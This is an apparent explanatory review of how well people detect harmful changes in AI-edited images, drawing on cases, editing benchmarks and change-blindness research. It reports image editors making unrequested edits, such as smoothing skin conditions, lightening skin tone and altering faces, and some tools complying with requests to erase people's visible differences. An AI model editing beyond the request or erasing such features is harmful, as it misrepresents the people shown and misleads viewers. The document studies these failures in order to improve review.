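# Can human reviewers catch subtle harmful changes in AI-edited images?

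## What must a reviewer of AI-edited images catch, and how is success measured?

AI image editors alter an existing photograph on request, for example to brighten the sky, clean up the background or remove a stranger from a beach. Often the edit is local, so one part of the image changes and the rest still shows the original scene. A reviewer, who may be a newsletter editor, a content moderator, a doctor or the person who typed the request, then has to decide whether the picture is fit to use. This can be difficult because a picture can pass for an ordinary photograph and still misrepresent a person or an event.

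Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, found such a picture of herself in a workplace newsletter. She has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition in which the skin grows too fast and blisters easily. In the picture her skin was smooth, and the redness and the hard skin on her hands were gone. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) takes its title from her reaction. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images without intending to change how anyone looked. The design company Canva said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Morgan had a particular reason to mind the change, because she had hoped that popular culture would show more visible disabilities like hers, as the BBC's *Rare skin condition leads to stares and comments from strangers* reported when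 she was 26.

BBC Wales separately gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and told the tools to make the person "normal". According to Tech Times UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences at the first attempt and left clothing and hair alone, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini also refused on a second photograph. There were too few attempts to tell how often any of these tools would comply. These harmful changes were requested. As far as anyone has established, nobody asked for the change in Morgan's case, so it looks like an unrequested change, meaning one that the editor made but the person who wanted the edit did not ask for.

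### Two ways to edit a photograph

Instruction-based editing is more likely than inpainting to make changes the user didn't request. In inpainting, the user or a program first draws a mask that marks the pixels to edit. The model generates new content for that region, and the software keeps the rest of the photograph. Instruction-based editing needs no mask. The user types a sentence ("make the jacket red"), and the model locates the jacket but may redraw the whole picture.

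Developers generally train instruction-based editors on large sets of before-and-after pairs, as Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) explain in *ManipShield*. The model learns to produce something that resembles the original wherever the instruction does not apply, but how closely depends on the training, because nothing in the procedure forces it to copy the untouched pixels. Some changes outside the target are desirable. Removing a lamp from a room should also remove its glow from the wall, and Xu and colleagues note that editors often alter areas beyond the target to keep the image consistent. Unfortunately, the same freedom lets the model alter a face.

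People have noticed AI edits changing parts of their photos they did not ask to change. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities reflecting default biases* quotes the BBC on Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye and asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a picture. It changed her face and evened out her eyes. She explained her eye condition and told it to leave her face alone, but that did not help. Smith (2026) describes much the same experience in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*.

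*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) measured, on a small scale, how much AI editors change outside the region they were asked to edit. Five current commercial configurations (two tiers of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3) were given synthetic faces and asked to preview a facelift or a nose operation. Each request also listed things to avoid, such as skin smoothing and wrinkle removal. Ilyosbekov kept the raw output and made a second version by cutting out the requested region and pasting it onto the original through a mask. The study measured the average colour difference from the original, both inside the target region and in a zone around the forehead and eyes that should not have changed.

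In the raw outputs, the median difference was 6.6 in the target and 3.14 in the protected zone, so the unintended change was nearly half as strong as the intended edit. With the mask, the difference in the protected zone dropped to 0.04, while the target kept a difference of 6.1. The masked figure is low largely because the software copied those pixels from the original. The raw figure is more informative, but it comes from fifteen faces with one output per condition, and FLUX 3 mostly returned near-copies when asked for a facelift. The typical failure was general beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Morgan's photograph was changed in a similar way, although no evidence links these editors to her case.

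A mask protects only the area outside it, and only if it is in the right place. In early runs on faces in profile, Ilyosbekov's software pasted a translucent "ghost nose" onto the cheek. Inside the mask, the model can still change more than the user wanted. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, calls this "over modification" and gives the example of a T-shirt that turns into a hoodie when the user asked only for a new colour.

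### What the changes alter, and where they come from

The best-documented harmful changes are to a person's apparent identity. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, through three editors with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. No instruction asked for a change of race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models rated the 5,040 results, and they judged that 62–71% of the outputs, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits and 44% for White portraits.

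Those percentages are somewhat uncertain. Seo and colleagues also had people rate 500 of the images on a five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin. Across the three editors, the human averages ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI averages on the same images ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. People's ratings showed the same differences between racial groups, but only about a third as much lightening. Either the AI judges overestimate the lightening or people miss some of it, and we can't tell which from these ratings.

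A harmful AI edit may have reached print at Stanford, where a student says that AI edits to a university dining advertisement changed his race and gender, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026).

Changing a few pixels can change the whole meaning of text or numbers, for example by altering one digit on a prescription, a price tag or a licence plate. Xu and colleagues collected 455,000 AI-edited images from 25 editing models. Three of their twelve categories of edit cover text: lettering in a scene, handwriting and scanned documents.

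Reviewers must also catch harmful edits to photographs that serve as evidence. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical phone filter that deletes a bystander as clutter from a photo later found to show a crime scene. This example also involves removing an object or person, so the groups overlap. Adding or removing a stop sign does little harm in a holiday photo but a great deal in an insurance claim.

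The obvious risk in editing medical images is that a finding, such as a lesion, appears or disappears. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026), which studies deliberate edits to photographs of the retina, reports that even minor edits could also remove the features that tie an image to a particular patient, and that a realistic-looking result did not guarantee that the patient had stayed the same. With one of the three editing methods, set to favour a successful edit over preservation, human readers judged the original and edited images to show different eyes more often than the same eye. With the other two methods, they did about as well as on real pairs.

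Harmful changes can also come from either a person's intent or a model's error. *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (Wetherill, 2026) reports that people asked Grok to make Katie Piper, a television presenter who survived an acid attack, "look normal". ChatGPT, on the other hand, made an error when it evened out Naomi Bowman's eyes. Both pictures might look equally innocent to a stranger.

The origin of a harmful change matters for review because the usual test of an image editor catches only errors. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, scores "preservation", which is whether everything outside the requested changes remains faithful to the source. A requested change therefore never counts as a preservation error. This is a sensible way to grade software, but the compliant outputs in the BBC Wales test, with scars gone and clothing and hair intact, would pass.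 A reviewer who compares the picture only with the request will approve every harmful edit that was requested and carried out well.

### What makes an edit subtle

People call an edit subtle for at least three reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

An edit can be easy to miss because it covers a small area, has low visual contrast with what it replaced, or is plausible in the scene. A changed digit on a licence plate is tiny, but it may be crisp black on white and clearly visible to anyone who looks there. Skin made a shade lighter across a whole face covers a large area, but no single spot looks different enough to draw the eye. Turning day into night strongly alters nearly every pixel, but someone who never saw the original has no reason to suspect it, because streets do look like that at night. Plausibility depends on the scene, so a stop sign that fits a street corner would look absurd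 in a kitchen, even at the same size and in the same red.

These properties vary separately, so saying that people catch or miss "subtle edits" means little without saying which kind. The first two can be measured, as a share of the pixels and as a colour difference, but plausibility depends on what the viewer knows. Morgan noticed her smooth hands at once, but a stranger would find nothing odd in them.

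When Xu and colleagues marked up their images, they counted a region as manipulated only if people could perceive a change of meaning or appearance there, because they considered imperceptible changes unlikely to matter. This is a reasonable way to ignore pixel noise, but their annotators were trained and saw the original next to the edited version. Someone skimming a newsletter would notice far less.

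### What happens when nobody notices

If AI-edited pictures change what people remember, a missed edit does more harm than leaving a picture slightly false. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a group led from the MIT Media Lab that includes the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether they do. They showed 200 people in the United States the same 24 photographs for two minutes. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set, which differed across four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which 12 of the 24 had been edited with Photoshop's AI tools, for example to change a woman's expression, add a military vehicle or remove melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's made from the untouched photographs and the other's from the edited set.

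All participants then answered questions about the original photographs, with the crucial detail blanked out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Wrong answers counted as false memories, but "unsure" answers did not.

| What the group saw the second time | False memories, of 12 questions | Share | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 2.3 | 19% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the same photographs | 2.8 | 24% | 4.4 |
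| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 31% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 39% | 5.4 |

The edited photographs raised false memories to 1.67 times the control rate, and the videos of edited photographs raised them to 2.05 times. Edits to people led to the most errors (42% with edited stills, against 19% in the control group). The groups did not differ on the 12 unedited photographs, so carelessness in one group is unlikely to explain the result. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor scepticism towards the media made a significant difference.

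Participants took the test within minutes, so it doesn't show how long the false memories last. It also didn't measure whether they had noticed the edits, and some may have spotted a change but later mixed up which version came first. Even so, the conditions were favourable for catching edits. Participants had seen the originals, knew that the second set was a "filtered" version of the first, and saw it labelled "AI-enhanced image". The label indicated that something might have changed but not what, and it did not prevent the false memories.

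### What the reviewer sees, and what the reviewer has to decide

In single-image review, the reviewer judges an edited image without access to the original. The only clues are things that look wrong in themselves, such as a melted finger or a shadow on the wrong side, so a well-made, plausible edit may leave nothing to find. In paired review, the reviewer can compare the edited image with the original but may still miss the difference. The participants in the false-memory experiment were somewhere between the two, since they had seen the original but could not go back to it.

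Instruction-based editors complicate paired review because they may redraw the whole picture. A comparison then turns up differences in many places, most of them harmless. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) uses difference maps, which mark where an edited image departs from its original. The maps highlight a fox and a woman's appearance in edits unrelated to either.

The reviewer's decision also has three parts: detecting that the image has changed, locating the change, and judging whether it does harm. To judge harm, the reviewer needs to know the request, the purpose of the picture and sometimes the person in it. Much of the research on manipulated images concerns detection and localization, but in a queue of AI-edited images, the reviewer already knows that every image has changed. Whoever assembled Morgan's newsletter may well have known that AI had handled the photographs, but they also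 needed to know that it had changed her skin and that this mattered.

### Measuring how well reviewers do

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of altered images that a reviewer flags. A reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, so the measure is of little use without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered or harmless images that the reviewer flags. If the task is to find harmful changes among AI edits, flagging a harmless edit is a false alarm, even though the image has changed.

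Psychologists combine the two rates with a tool called signal detection theory. Imagine that every image gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion, from none to overwhelming. Altered images produce more of it on average than unaltered ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some cut-off, and that cut-off is the criterion: how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an image. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It describes how well someone tells altered from unaltered images, separately from how ready they are to say "altered". Assuming that the two distributions have the same width, the formula is

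d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative.

If a reviewer flags 60% of the altered images and 28% of the unaltered ones, then z(0.60) is 0.253, z(0.28) is −0.583, and d′ is 0.253 + 0.583, or about 0.84. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while flagging 84% of altered images and 16% of unaltered ones gives a d′ of about 2. A d′ of 0.84 is therefore better than guessing, but not by enough to rely on for evidence or medical images.

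The same reviewer can produce very different hit rates by moving the criterion. How much this matters in practice depends on prevalence, the share of reviewed images that contain a harmful change. Take a queue of 10,000 images with a prevalence of 1%, so that 100 are harmful, and keep d′ at 0.84 throughout:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful images caught, of 100 | Harmless images flagged, of 9,900 |
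|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 21% | 5% | 21 | about 500 |
| Middling | 60% | 28% | 60 | about 2,800 |
| Lenient | 90% | 67% | 90 | about 6,600 |

With the middling criterion, only about 2% of the flags are correct. In an experiment where half the images are altered, 68% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a reviewer who approves all 10,000 images without looking is right 99% of the time. A reported hit rate is therefore of little use for judging performance on a real queue unless the false-alarm rate and the prevalence are also reported.

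Localization needs a different score, usually IoU (intersection over union). IoU is the area of overlap between the region someone marked and the region that changed, divided by the total area the two cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A box of the right size placed half its width too far to the left scores only 0.33.

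## Why do people miss large differences between two pictures?

People miss even large differences between an original picture and an edited one, although a reviewer who has both could in principle find every difference. Psychologists call this change blindness. A person sees two views of a scene and fails to notice a difference that is obvious once someone points it out. This happens even to people who know there is a change and are looking for it. A related failure is inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is on something else.

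In the early 1990s the psychologist John Grimes showed that people often miss large changes made to a photograph while their eyes are moving. In one picture, two cowboys on a bench exchanged heads, and half the viewers didn't notice. Ronald Rensink heard Grimes present this work and later took it up at a laboratory funded by the carmaker Nissan, which wanted to know why drivers hit things directly in front of them. The laboratory couldn't afford equipment that changes a picture during an eye movement, so Rensink imitated the blur of a moving eye with a brief blank screen. Rensink (2018) recalls in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen* that he hoped the blank would delay people by about a second, but the first colleague who tried it stared at the screen for much longer.

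### The flicker experiments

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, used 48 colour photographs of real scenes and made one altered copy of each, in which a single object or area had appeared or disappeared, changed colour, or moved. The screen showed the original twice, then the altered copy twice. Each showing lasted 240 milliseconds (about a quarter of a second) and was followed by a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds, so the picture switched every 640 milliseconds. This cycle repeated for up to 60 seconds. Observers could look wherever they liked. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then described what was changing and how, which ruled out lucky guesses.

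Ten people took part in each experiment. They knew a change was coming and which three kinds it could be, and they had practised on six examples. The changes were also large, covering about 4% of the picture on average.

To test whether it matters what changes, the researchers first asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly. An object counted as of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and as marginal if none did. The central and marginal changes were about equally strong in brightness and colour, but the marginal ones were over 20% larger.

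Observers took 10.9 seconds on average (17.1 switches between the two pictures) to find a marginal change, and 4.7 seconds (7.3 switches) to find a central one. In some pictures they took about 50 seconds (more than 80 switches). One marginal change moved a railing behind some people by about a sixth of the picture's height, and observers took 10.4 seconds to find it. They took 2.6 seconds to find a helicopter that had moved about as far.

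The researchers then removed the grey fields, so that one version directly replaced the other. Viewers now needed an average of 1.4 switches, or 0.9 seconds, to find the change, and the time no longer depended on whether the change was central or marginal. With the grey fields, which each lasted less than a tenth of a second, finding a marginal change had taken about twelve times as long.

A lack of time to memorise each picture does not seem to explain the observers' difficulty. A second experiment showed each version without interruption for 560 milliseconds, with the grey field only at the switch between versions, and search times did not change significantly. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000), in *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, gave observers eight seconds with the original before the flicker began and asked them to remember as much of it as they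 could, but the observers found the changes no faster.

People can see a changing object, such as the railing, through the flicker if they know to watch it, so poor visibility doesn't explain why they miss the change. The 1997 team tested this by showing a word or two before each trial that named a part of the scene. When the cue always named the part that changed, most of the difficulty went away, and the gap between central and marginal changes was no longer significant. In another version, half the cues named the wrong part. The correct cues still helped a great deal, while the wrong ones slowed people only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance.

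### Why a brief blank makes the search so slow

When an object changes in front of someone, the change produces a motion signal that draws attention to it. A blank screen between the two pictures makes the whole display change at once, which masks that signal. Viewers then have to check items one by one, guided by whatever looks interesting or stands out. For each item, they must remember how it looked before the blank and compare that with how it looks afterwards.

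*Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) reports that people can attend to only four or five items at a time and can see only one change at any given moment. Having checked an item earlier doesn't help much. Rensink and colleagues proposed that a viewer sees an object change only while attending to it, so the object can change unnoticed once attention moves on. Someone who studied the railing and then moved on to the people in front of it would have to return to the railing to notice a change there.

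Blinks and film cuts hide changes, as a blank screen does. So do "mudsplashes", a few patches flashed elsewhere on the picture and named after mud hitting a windscreen. The changing object stays in full view, yet people still take a long time to find it, though less long than with a blank screen. AI editors that redraw the whole picture may create a similar problem, because small harmless differences would produce motion signals all over the image if a viewer switched directly between the original and the edit. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

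George and Flombaum (2026) argue in *Attention in crisis*, a conference presentation, that flicker results arise from how the visual system pools information, merging neighbouring details before a person can tell them apart. Their three experiments and a simulation account for the difficulty without any limit on attention. If they are right, the textbook explanation based on attention needs revising, but people still take a long time to find the changes.

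### What the search times imply for a five-second review

Average search times don't show what share of changes a reviewer would find before a deadline. People took slightly less than five seconds on average to find a central change and more than twice as long to find a marginal one, but a reviewer with five seconds for each pair of pictures could still miss some central changes and catch some marginal ones.

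The average search time doesn't determine how many changes a reviewer would catch in five seconds, as a few made-up distributions show. If an observer had the same chance of finding the change in every second of searching, five seconds would be enough for about 65% of the central changes and 37% of the marginal ones. If every marginal change took about 11 seconds, the reviewer would catch none of them in five. If half took three seconds and the other half just under nineteen, the average would still be 10.9 seconds, but the reviewer would catch half. Search times usually have a long tail of very slow cases, as the 50-second searches suggest, so the first distribution is probably closer to the truth than the second, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm this. Five seconds is less than half the average time people took to find a marginal change when they knew there was one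 to find.

The flicker task was easier than real review in one respect, because every trial contained a change and observers never had to decide that a pair was unchanged and stop looking. Without unchanged pairs, the experiments also provide no false-alarm rate or d′. The task was harder in another respect, because the pictures vanished three times a second, a condition few reviewers face.

Observers in the flicker experiments were also slow to find changes rather than unable to find them. They misidentified only about 1.2% of the changes, and the averages include only correct answers. Rensink and colleagues do not say separately how many searches reached the 60-second limit, but nearly all observers seem to have eventually found nearly all the changes.

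The flicker observers succeeded partly because the change kept happening. In *Picture Changes During Blinks*, O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000) showed the same 48 scenes to ten students and switched the picture only when the student blinked. After 15 blinks or 48 seconds, the computer made the change in plain sight. The flicker display would have switched 75 times in 48 seconds. Students usually found a central change at the first blink, but the most common outcome for a marginal change was not finding it before the computer revealed it. A reviewer who glances between two pictures a few times is more like the blinking students than the flicker observers.

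### Comparisons closer to real review

Paired review often shows two pictures side by side, with no flashing and nothing to remember, but people can still miss differences between them. In *Comparison blindness*, Scott-Brown, Baker and Orbach (2000) asked observers to judge differences in contrast between two patterns, each made of a few simple elements. Both patterns were visible at once near the centre of gaze, so observers didn't have to move their eyes. Comparing the patterns across space was as hard as comparing them across time. A cue to the right element made the difference easy to see, as it had in the flicker task. The experiment doesn't give a miss rate for edited images, because photographs contain far more than a few elements and reviewers can study them for longer.

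When comparing photographs side by side, people seem to use the meaning of the scene to decide where to look. *The Effects of Scene Inversion on Change Blindness* (2000) describes an experiment with pairs of images shown simultaneously, half of them upside down. People found changes to central items faster in the upright pairs, but turning the pictures upside down, which makes a scene harder to interpret, removed that advantage. In a flickering display, the advantage remained even when the pictures were upside down. The researchers concluded that flicker searches depend more on what stands out visually, which contradicts Rensink and colleagues' view that interest in the object guides them. A side-by-side reviewer who is guided by meaning will look first at the people in the foreground and may never check the stop sign behind them.

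A reviewer can also look at the original, close it and then open the edited version. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested a similar sequence in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. One group saw each original for about 11 seconds, then a grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version, which stayed up until they clicked on the place that had changed. A second group watched the original dissolve into the altered version over 12 seconds, with no interruption. These two groups had 11 to 13 people each. A third group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the researchers might have altered, and nine more people saw a quick, direct swap from the original to the altered version.

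| What people saw | Found an added or removed object | Found a colour change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct swap, no interruption | 97% | 92% |
| Gradual change over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Original, grey screen, altered version | 57% | 41% |
| One picture only (guessing) | 16% | 20% |

All of these people except the guessers were searching for one change they knew was there. With a single look at the original, they found somewhat more than half of the objects and fewer than half of the colour changes. Those figures are probably a little too high, because some correct clicks must have been guesses. If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the third group did, the true detection rates with the grey screen were closer to 49% for objects and 26% for colours.

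It is more surprising that people missed the gradual changes, since nothing masked them. The changes were too slow to draw attention, though people could see them happening if they watched the right spot. Simons and colleagues suspect that people also used the wrong strategy, waiting for the change to catch their eye instead of memorising the scene. One participant in a pilot study realised this, so she studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the end of the film and then looked for what was different.

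In these experiments, neither the size of a change nor the strength of its colour difference reliably predicted whether people found it. The altered regions covered between about 0.15% and 12% of the image. Colour difference mattered in only one condition, where people found the weaker changes more often, which is hard to explain. Size must matter at some point, because nobody can see a change to a single pixel, but within this range a reviewer can't assume that larger edits are more likely to be noticed.

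### How well people judge their own ability

Most people find these results hard to believe. In 2000 Daniel Levin and colleagues called the mistaken belief that one would notice such changes "change blindness blindness". They described changes from earlier experiments to participants, including one in which a stranger replaced the person someone was talking to. The participants predicted a success rate of 83% for changes that only 11% of people in those experiments had noticed, according to *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007).

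Beck and colleagues made pairs of photographs of rooms and tabletops containing 4 to 11 objects. The two photographs in each pair differed by one object, such as a clock replaced with a picture. Twenty-three students, told to look for a change, saw the first photograph for two seconds, a blank for a fifth of a second and then the second photograph. They identified 78% of the changes overall, 96% when there were four objects and 68% when there were eleven. Another 102 students were instead told to search the first photograph for a pair of glasses, which wasn't there. When they were told afterwards that something had changed, 38% had noticed what it was.

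Two more groups saw the changes marked with arrows and said whether they would have noticed them. For deliberate search, their predictions were accurate, if slightly low, at 71%. For unexpected changes, 83% of the group expected to catch most, more than twice the share of students who caught theirs. In a follow-up, the researchers explained that the viewer would be busy looking for glasses, but the predictions barely changed.

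So a reviewer whose job is to find edits may have a fair idea of how many they miss. *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* reports similar results. People searching for changes found about 75% of them, and their confidence generally matched their accuracy. They were more confident when a change was present than when there was none, although they were no more accurate. The person most likely to be overconfident is someone who isn't looking for edits, like the editor of the newsletter that carried Rhiannon Morgan's altered photograph, who was presumably focused on the layout.

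People can also misjudge how well others will spot changes, by either overestimating or underestimating them. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments About Others' Change Detection Abilities*, Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021) used a card trick in which the magician secretly swaps the cards. They told 60 people about the swap and asked how many viewers in ten would notice it. The average answer was 4.1 for a subtle swap, in which only the suits changed, and 5.1 for an obvious one, in which a mixture of red and black cards became all red. When 80 other people watched the trick without being told, 22.5% noticed the subtle swap and 72.5% the obvious one. Those who noticed the swap predicted that 5.7 viewers in ten would notice it, while those who missed it predicted 3.0. A manager who happens to spot the edit in a sample picture might therefore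 expect too much of the review team.

### Is the original forgotten, or never compared?

Psychologists still disagree about why viewers miss large differences. Rensink and colleagues first took their results as evidence that people never form a complete, detailed picture of their surroundings. They proposed that viewers lose anything they aren't paying attention to as soon as the next image replaces it. Others went further and claimed that the brain stores no picture of the scene at all, and that people look again whenever they need a detail.

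Missing a change does not prove that the viewer kept no detailed copy of the first picture. To notice a change, the viewer has to retain something about the first picture and then compare it with the second, and a failure at either step means the change is missed. Simons and Ambinder (2005) point out in *Change Blindness* that even a perfect stored copy would not help someone who never made the comparison. Simons and Rensink list four ways in which a detailed copy could exist and the change still go unnoticed. The copy might fade too soon, be in a part of the visual system that the comparison cannot access, be in an unsuitable format, or be usable but never used. No experiment up to then had ruled out all four.

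Some evidence suggests that people store a copy of the first picture even when they miss a change. Simons and Ambinder describe a memory test in which people who had missed a change could still recognise both the old object and the new one more often than chance. Simons and Rensink mention viewers who don't notice a building fade out of a photograph over 12 seconds, but realise that it had disappeared when the first version returns. Since they didn't see it fade, they must have kept some record of it.

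Other evidence suggests that people often have no stored record of what they saw. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change blindness* (2018) cites experiments in which one experimenter secretly took another's place during a conversation. Whether participants noticed the switch was strongly related to whether they could later recognise the people involved. This suggests that those who missed it had stored the faces less well, rather than merely failing to compare them. Failures to store and failures to compare probably both occur. Rensink himself now says that the original paper went too far, and that change blindness reveals little about how much static detail people store.

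If a reviewer can no longer see the original but still has some memory of it, a specific question, such as whether there was a building behind the trees, might help them notice the change. It can't help if they never stored that detail. A reviewer with both pictures on the screen can look at the original again, so they don't depend on memory in the same way. They still have to compare the right parts, and Scott-Brown and colleagues' observers found that hard even with two simple patterns in front of them.

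## Why do people look at an altered region and still miss the edit?

A reviewer can look straight at an edit without noticing it, or notice it without recognising it as false. Psychologists call it a look-but-fail-to-see error when a person's eyes land on the relevant region but the person does not report what is there. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) give the examples of overlooking car keys on a cluttered desk, a repeated word in a carefully proofread email and a motorcycle at a junction.

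One cause of these errors is inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Unlike change blindness, it can happen with a single picture, and the missed detail is usually one that people had no reason to look for. A reviewer who has only the edited picture can overlook an extra finger while checking the caption.

### The gorilla experiments

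In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Viewers counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds. The researchers then asked viewers increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

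Of 192 viewers, 46% missed the event. Some videos showed the players as see-through figures laid over one another, which made the task harder, but even in ordinary footage a third of viewers missed the event. Viewers who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes missed it more often (55%) than those who kept one count (36%). In an extra version shown to 12 viewers, the gorilla stopped in the middle, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and half the viewers still missed it.

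Viewers were also more likely to notice the gorilla when they were following the team of the same color. The gorilla was black, and 58% of people following the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. If the same holds for photographs, a reviewer checking that a jacket has turned red may be more likely to notice a reddened wall than a missing road sign.

People can also look at one place while attending to another. Simons and Chabris describe earlier experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, in which people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. When the cross was at the centre of gaze and an unexpected object appeared slightly to the side, about 25% of people missed the object. When the cross was to the side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking, about 75% missed it.

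Experts make the same kind of error with the kinds of images they know well. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists (83%) did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at its location.

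However, nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas. Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on that study, makes this point in a later paper, *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017). He and his coauthors add that people counting passes stop missing the gorilla when they are told to watch for one. A radiologist who ignores something irrelevant to the patient's lungs may even be searching efficiently. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found five radiology papers on the subject, and some of them used unexpected findings that did matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

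Warning reviewers about one kind of edit may help them catch only that kind. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already expected a gorilla. They were so busy watching for it that they overlooked other unexpected events, as Simons recounts in *But did you see the gorilla*. Reviewers told to watch for altered faces could similarly miss an altered sign.

### What people take in without noticing

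In most of these experiments, people count as having missed the object if they say they noticed nothing unusual. Someone who half-saw something might also say this, out of caution. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025).

In the first experiment, people again judged the arms of a cross, which appeared for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told everyone there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107 who had reported noticing nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger follow-up, even the people who were highly confident they had seen nothing did better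 than chance as a group.

The 63.6% score could equally mean that about 27% of those people knew the side and the rest guessed, or that most of them had a faint impression. Each person saw the line only once, so the data can't separate these explanations or show which individuals had seen something.

The researchers also measured people's caution by asking the same question of people who had been shown no extra object. In the last experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display. For some of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the display for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. These rates give a d′ of 2.0 and a somewhat strict criterion. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, people would have reported about 84% of the shapes, but the false-alarm rate would have risen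 to about 16%.

Reviewers therefore sometimes seem to miss an edit when they are actually reluctant to speak up. A review team might catch more edits, but also raise more false alarms, if reviewers could flag a picture that seems wrong without having to say why.

Reviewers probably couldn't recall much about an edit they failed to notice. In the experiment with the moving shapes, people who had noticed nothing could tell a circle from a triangle with a d′ of only 0.23, or about 55% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. They did no better than chance at naming the side of the screen where the shape had appeared. The researchers could also ask these questions only because they knew what had appeared. Someone running a review queue usually doesn't know what an editor has changed, so they can't ask the reviewer such specific questions.

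Nartker and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the view that people are unaware of anything they don't attend to. They suggest that inattention reduces awareness but doesn't eliminate it, though they acknowledge that people might be using information unconsciously. The practical consequences for a reviewer are much the same either way.

### Tracking people's eyes over AI-edited photographs

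In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) used webcam-based software to estimate where 59 online participants looked while they judged whether AI had modified a photograph. Each of the 60 photographs came in five versions: the original and four edits, which were either small or large and either plausible or implausible. Participants saw only one version of each photograph, so this was single-image review.

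The small edits were meant to cover 5–10% of the picture and the large ones 25–40%. In one photograph, the small edit replaced a dog with a cat (plausible) or a toaster (implausible), while the large edit replaced a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. A language model planned the replacements and an inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, produced them. The software then restored all the pixels outside the mask. Deng also had GPT-4o check each image for visible flaws and regenerated those that failed, so that poor rendering wouldn't give the edits away.

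The main analysis covers 1,704 trials with edited images. Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of them (81%) but correctly said that the picture had been edited in only 841 (49%). They never looked at the edited region in the other 323 trials, so at least 540 of the 863 misses (63%) were look-but-fail-to-see errors.

Deng then estimated how plausibility and size affected four outcomes:

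| Outcome | Implausible rather than plausible | Large rather than small | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the edit, relative to its area | +0.160 (p = 0.411) | −1.956 (p < 0.001) | −0.160 (p = 0.559) |
| Correctly judged as edited | +0.774 (p < 0.001) | +0.259 (p = 0.011) | +0.451 (p = 0.027) |
| Looked at but missed | −0.611 (p < 0.001) | +0.229 (p = 0.026) | −0.549 (p = 0.008) |
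| Response time (logarithm) | −0.066 (p = 0.238) | −0.012 (p = 0.838) | −0.057 (p = 0.457) |

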